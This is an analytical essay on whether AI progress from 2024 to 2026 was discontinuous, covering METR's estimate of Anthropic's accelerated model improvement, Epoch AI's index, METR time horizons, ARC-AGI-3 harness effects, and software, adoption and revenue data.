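METR's best guess is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have risen on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

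Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 if METR includes models from all developers. METR says this difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025, the baseline period, may have been unusually slow.

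METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez writes that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but can't explain why it has lasted. METR guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

If the total pace is 1.9 times the old one, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, then AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. On these central figures, someone who counts the whole acceleration could say that Anthropic has roughly reached the threshold of two years of progress in one, while someone who counts only AI's part could say that it hasn't. The confidence interval is wide enough that either conclusion could be wrong.

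METR's staff lean towards thinking that Anthropic has crossed the company's early-warning threshold, according to a comment by METR's Ajeya Cotra that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the threshold, although METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

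Outsiders can't check most of this, so readers have to take the 80 percent figure largely on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and could show other developers how to go faster. These reasons are understandable, but, as he accepted, the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

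Surveys of Anthropic's staff don't fill the gap. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model estimated, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

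Even if an answer of 12 is accurate, the company might move only twice as fast. If AI made about 55 percent of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, all the work together would take about half as long. For example, a researcher who writes code in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for the experiment to run.

Earlier forecasts are a better guide to how surprising the acceleration was. Mowshowitz writes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that range, though its low estimate of 1.3 matches the top of it.

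If METR is right, the slope of Anthropic's progress has changed, but there has been no single large step. The slope might not change if progress were plotted against effort instead of time, because effort would have to include the labour of AI agents. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

### The step at o1-preview

On Epoch AI's index, the best score was 125.8 when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and 130.0 in June 2024. In September 2024, o1-preview scored 135.9, a gain of 5.9 points in less than three months. The number of years of progress this gain equals depends on the earlier rate.

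| Rate used for comparison | Points a year | How far ahead o1-preview was |
|---|---|---|
| From GPT-4 to June 2024 | 3.3 | 1.6 years |
| Epoch AI's longer trend before April 2024 | about 8 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI's trend after April 2024 | about 15 | 2 months |

The first row starts with GPT-4, which was exceptionally strong for its time, so the trend after it looks unusually flat. Epoch AI estimated that progress after April 2024 was about 90 percent faster than before, which implies the 8 points in the second row. The third row uses scores that nobody had in September 2024, so it can't show whether people at the time should have been surprised, but it helps show whether o1-preview was a one-off jump or an early point on a faster trend.

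All three figures are far below the ten-year cutoff that AI Impacts uses for a moderate discontinuity. They are also below a two-year cutoff, though 1.6 years is close to it.

Treating o1-preview as a single event may understate the change. OpenAI's o1, which used the same approach, reached 142.3 in December 2024. Together, the two models gained 12.3 points in under six months. o1 was more than three years ahead of the trend from GPT-4, about a year ahead of the longer trend and about four months ahead of the later one. With a two-year cutoff, it would count as a discontinuity only on the first baseline. A forecasting question would need to specify whether it covers one model or a new method.

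After its slope changed in 2024, the index kept rising at about the new rate. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the period since September 2024.

This may be compatible with METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic nearly doubled after October 2025, because Epoch AI's trend follows the best released model from any company, while METR's follows one company and includes unreleased models. A company that was catching up with its rivals could double its pace without changing the overall trend much. METR's figure of 1.4 across developers suggests that part of the acceleration extends beyond Anthropic, but it's hard to say how much from METR's evidence.

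### How long a task AI can complete

METR's time horizon measures capability in a different unit, the time a skilled person would need to complete a task. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. The tasks are mostly in software and related research.

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
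| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon doubled about every 174 days on average. From there to GPT-5 it doubled about every 89 days, and from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 about every 104 days. This is a clear acceleration, but no step in any of these intervals is much larger than the steps around it.

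In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR fitted trends to a larger set of models. The time horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Those rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year, so forecasters extending "the METR trend" could disagree almost fivefold after one year. In March METR corrected an error that had raised recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, which is less than a month of progress at an 89-day doubling time.

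*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Its author expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies have been rapidly increasing the share of their computation spent on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Once that share is large, it can't keep growing so fast. On this view, the faster growth is temporary and can be explained without a discontinuity.

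METR's tasks have become too easy to measure the best models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR as saying that Claude Mythos Preview is at the upper end of what METR can measure without new tasks, and METR calls any value above 16 hours unreliable. If the next model could do tasks that take a person a month, the current tests might not distinguish it from one that could do two days' work. METR's horizons for 2026 therefore can't rule out a jump above 16 hours.

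Measuring the task length at which a model succeeds half the time also leaves out much of what an employer needs. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Ord in which a model's chance of success decays exponentially as tasks get longer. Under that assumption, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of just under four hours, and 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. If the decay had the same form for every model, the horizons at all success rates would double over the same period, so the choice of success rate would change the length of the horizon but not its trend.

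### A rival curve

Other researchers think METR's data fit a curve that levels off. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the 15 models in METR's data that were the best of their time. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025, so by this account the slowdown had already begun when the paper appeared in February 2026.

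The sigmoid's mean squared error was about 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve, but the two curves were fitted to minimise different errors. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for a weak model and a strong one. Ge and colleagues fit the horizon itself, so an error of 20 minutes on GPT-5 counts a hundred times as much as an error of 2 minutes on GPT-4. The sigmoid naturally does better on the measure it was fitted to. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair and that they tested the curves on the same data they used to fit them.

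Later results count heavily against the simple sigmoid, which levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. In METR's January table, the horizon was 60 minutes in February 2025 and 214 minutes in August, so a sigmoid with its inflection point between those months should level off between two and about seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. Ge and colleagues used METR's earlier set of tasks, so the numbers aren't exactly comparable, but the difference is large.

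Their second model, which is harder to dismiss, treats a system's ability as the product of two parts, the base model and the training in reasoning, each following its own sigmoid. When one part flattens, the other is rising quickly, so the product can keep growing almost exponentially for a while. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly staggered sigmoids eventually flattens once the last part has passed its inflection point. On this view, exponential growth continues only if a new breakthrough replaces each old one.

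This model and METR's trend give similar forecasts until about July 2026 and then diverge. By then the best models had already reached the limit of METR's tasks, so its time horizons can't be used to tell which forecast is right. GPT-6 Astra's score on Epoch AI's index was still on trend in September, which is some evidence against an early plateau, but the index measures something different from METR's horizons. The two curves differ on whether the slope will hold, but neither has a jump, so a forecaster could accept either one and still reject a discontinuity.

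### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

At the stage of task performance, the sharpest change came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that a player has to work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published these results for the best models in 2026:

| Date | Model and test | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
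| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | −5.3 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | −0.8 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% | 0.5 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% | 6.9 |

The last column is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score. This treats the score as a success rate, which is only an approximation, and stretches both ends of the scale. In percentage points, the best score leapt from almost nothing to nearly two thirds in about six months. In log-odds, the rise was close to a straight line, at about 1.1 a month from March to July and about 1.0 a month from July to September.

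There are too few results to say which scale is better. The March score is also low partly because benchmark builders choose tasks that current AI fails. Scores on a new test usually start near zero and can then rise quickly, even if ability has been growing steadily. Someone looking for a discontinuity would need scores from older models and a reason to think the test measures a skill that mattered before the benchmark existed.

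The two September scores differ because the model was run with different harnesses, not because of progress over time. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It passes observations to the model, carries out its actions and may control what stays in its working memory. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every provider. The Provider Adapter harness used context-management features that OpenAI had designed. ARC Prize treats 62.7 percent as the like-for-like figure, while OpenAI says that Astra saturates the benchmark.

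Whether to count the harness as part of the system depends on what the score is for. A researcher comparing Astra with Claude Opus 5 should use the same harness for both, because otherwise a higher score may be due to the harness rather than the model. A company deciding whether to give Astra a job should test it with every tool it will use on that job. A safety tester should also try the strongest harness an attacker could obtain or build. If adding ordinary memory management raises a model's score from 62.7 to 99.9 percent, a test without it greatly underestimates what the model can do in practice.

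OpenAI could also have put part of the solution into the harness. If engineers had written software that recognised the kinds of puzzle in ARC-AGI-3, the score would partly reflect their work. It is more reasonable to count a general memory tool as part of the system, and running the same harness on unrelated tasks would help to show whether it was general or built for these puzzles. Other models should also be tested with equally good software. The 99.9 percent score can't be compared with any trend without earlier scores on the Provider Adapter harness, and both the model and the harness have changed since March's 0.50 percent.

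Tests closer to ordinary jobs show quick but uneven progress. Margondai and colleagues describe GDPval, OpenAI's set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. In blind grading, professionals judged the best 2025 model's work as good as or better than human experts' on just under half of the tasks, roughly triple the performance of the previous year's models. That comparison leaves out the time people spend explaining a task and checking the result.

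The time limit can determine whether AI agents or human experts score higher. On a test of AI research engineering reported in Stanford's 2025 AI Index, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents are now old, but the result is a good reason to publish scores for several time limits.

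### Software, revenue and adoption

Coding is one of the tasks AI has sped up most, so software is a good place to look for effects. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent. Software releases rose by only 30 percent, and downloads didn't rise to match.

On those figures, developers were producing 2.8 times as much coding activity but only 1.3 times as many releases, so each release involved more than twice as much activity. Some of the extra activity may have improved the products in ways that a count of releases doesn't measure. Some may have been changes too small to matter or code awaiting review. Downloads also depend on how much software people want. If users have no more time to try new programs, extra releases mostly compete with one another for the same downloads.

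Adoption has grown gradually. In August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18 to 22 percent in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, or about 6 percentage points a year. A Pew survey cited by Margondai and colleagues found that 21 percent of American workers did at least some of their work with AI in late 2025, up from 16 percent a year earlier.

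These are yes-or-no questions, so they can miss large changes in how much people use AI. A firm that went from testing a chatbot to running a whole department with agents would answer yes both times.

Revenue reflects heavier use as well as new customers. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate that would multiply it by 8 in a year.

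Todd finds that much of this apparent acceleration comes from a change in the mix of companies. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. Suppose one company starts with $10 billion in revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, though neither company's growth has accelerated. Whether the faster rate lasts depends on whether the second company can keep growing tenfold once it is the larger one.

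World output hasn't come close to doubling in four years, let alone one, so Christiano's test has not yet given an answer.

### Models that users don't see

Most of these figures depend on when a company releases a model, and in 2026 the best models were often unavailable to the public. The Indian Express reports that METR's assessment covered three unreleased Anthropic models, one that finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. Anthropic's staff could use a model for research before outsiders had anything comparable.

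Leaving those models out changes the apparent shape of progress. Mowshowitz writes that, with public models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped at Claude Mythos and that its rate did not otherwise change. Adding the internal models makes that argument untenable, because the trend then shows a lasting change of slope. Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at about 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

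A company can also create a jump for users by holding models back. Suppose its best internal score rises by 15 points a year, the same rate as on Epoch AI's index, and it releases nothing for 18 months. The next release gives users 22.5 points of progress at once, though the developers saw it happen gradually. AI Impacts' method subtracts the 18 months that have passed, so it would put that release zero years ahead of trend. If the internal pace had doubled during the wait, the release would gain 45 points and be 1.5 years ahead. Users would experience a jump in both cases, but the public index would depart from its trend only in the second.

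A developer can also release a model while restricting some of its abilities. GPT-6 Astra first went to a limited set of organisations, and its public version refuses advanced requests about breaking into computer systems. Its cyber abilities could therefore rise sharply inside OpenAI while ordinary users saw no change. Relaxing a restriction could also give users a sudden new ability without any new research or training. In September 2026 Reuters cited a report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, so the public record may not include that model.

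Even with the same model, outsiders may not get the same results as the company. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies run their models with vastly more computation than ordinary users can. To judge the danger from automated research, someone would need to measure what a company's best model does with the company's own resources.

Outside evaluators can give the public part of this information, but their reports may be late and incomplete. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes METR's conclusion, published in November, that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration under way. If progress was twice as fast as before, the three months from August to November contained about six months of progress at the old rate.

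### Verdicts for 2024 to 2026

| Stage | Measure | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work | Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads | Under 1% to 26% in six months | Sharp rise past a cutoff, with only two readings and no earlier trend |
| Capability, one company | Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models | About 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 | Probable change of slope; a doubling due to AI remains disputed |
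| Capability, all companies | o1-preview on Epoch AI's index | 2 months to 1.6 years ahead of trend | No discontinuity at a two-year or ten-year cutoff |
| Capability, all companies | Best score on Epoch AI's index | About 8 points a year before April 2024, 14 to 16 afterwards | Change of slope in 2024, then steady |
| Capability, all companies | METR's time horizon | Doubling every 89 days since 2024, compared with 196 since 2019 | Change of slope; no reliable reading above 16 hours |
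| Task performance | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months | Abrupt in percentage points, nearly steady in log-odds |
| Task performance | ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% in September 2026 | No verdict without earlier scores on that harness |
| Effects | Software output | Coding activity up as much as 180%, releases 30%, no matching rise in downloads | Large change in activity, much smaller change in what users receive |
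| Effects | American firms using AI | 18% to 22% in eight months | Gradual |
| Effects | Revenue of frontier AI companies | Growth of 3.2-fold, then 4.7-fold, then 8-fold a year | Accelerating, largely because Anthropic's share grew |
| Effects | World output | No four-year or one-year doubling | Christiano's test undecided |
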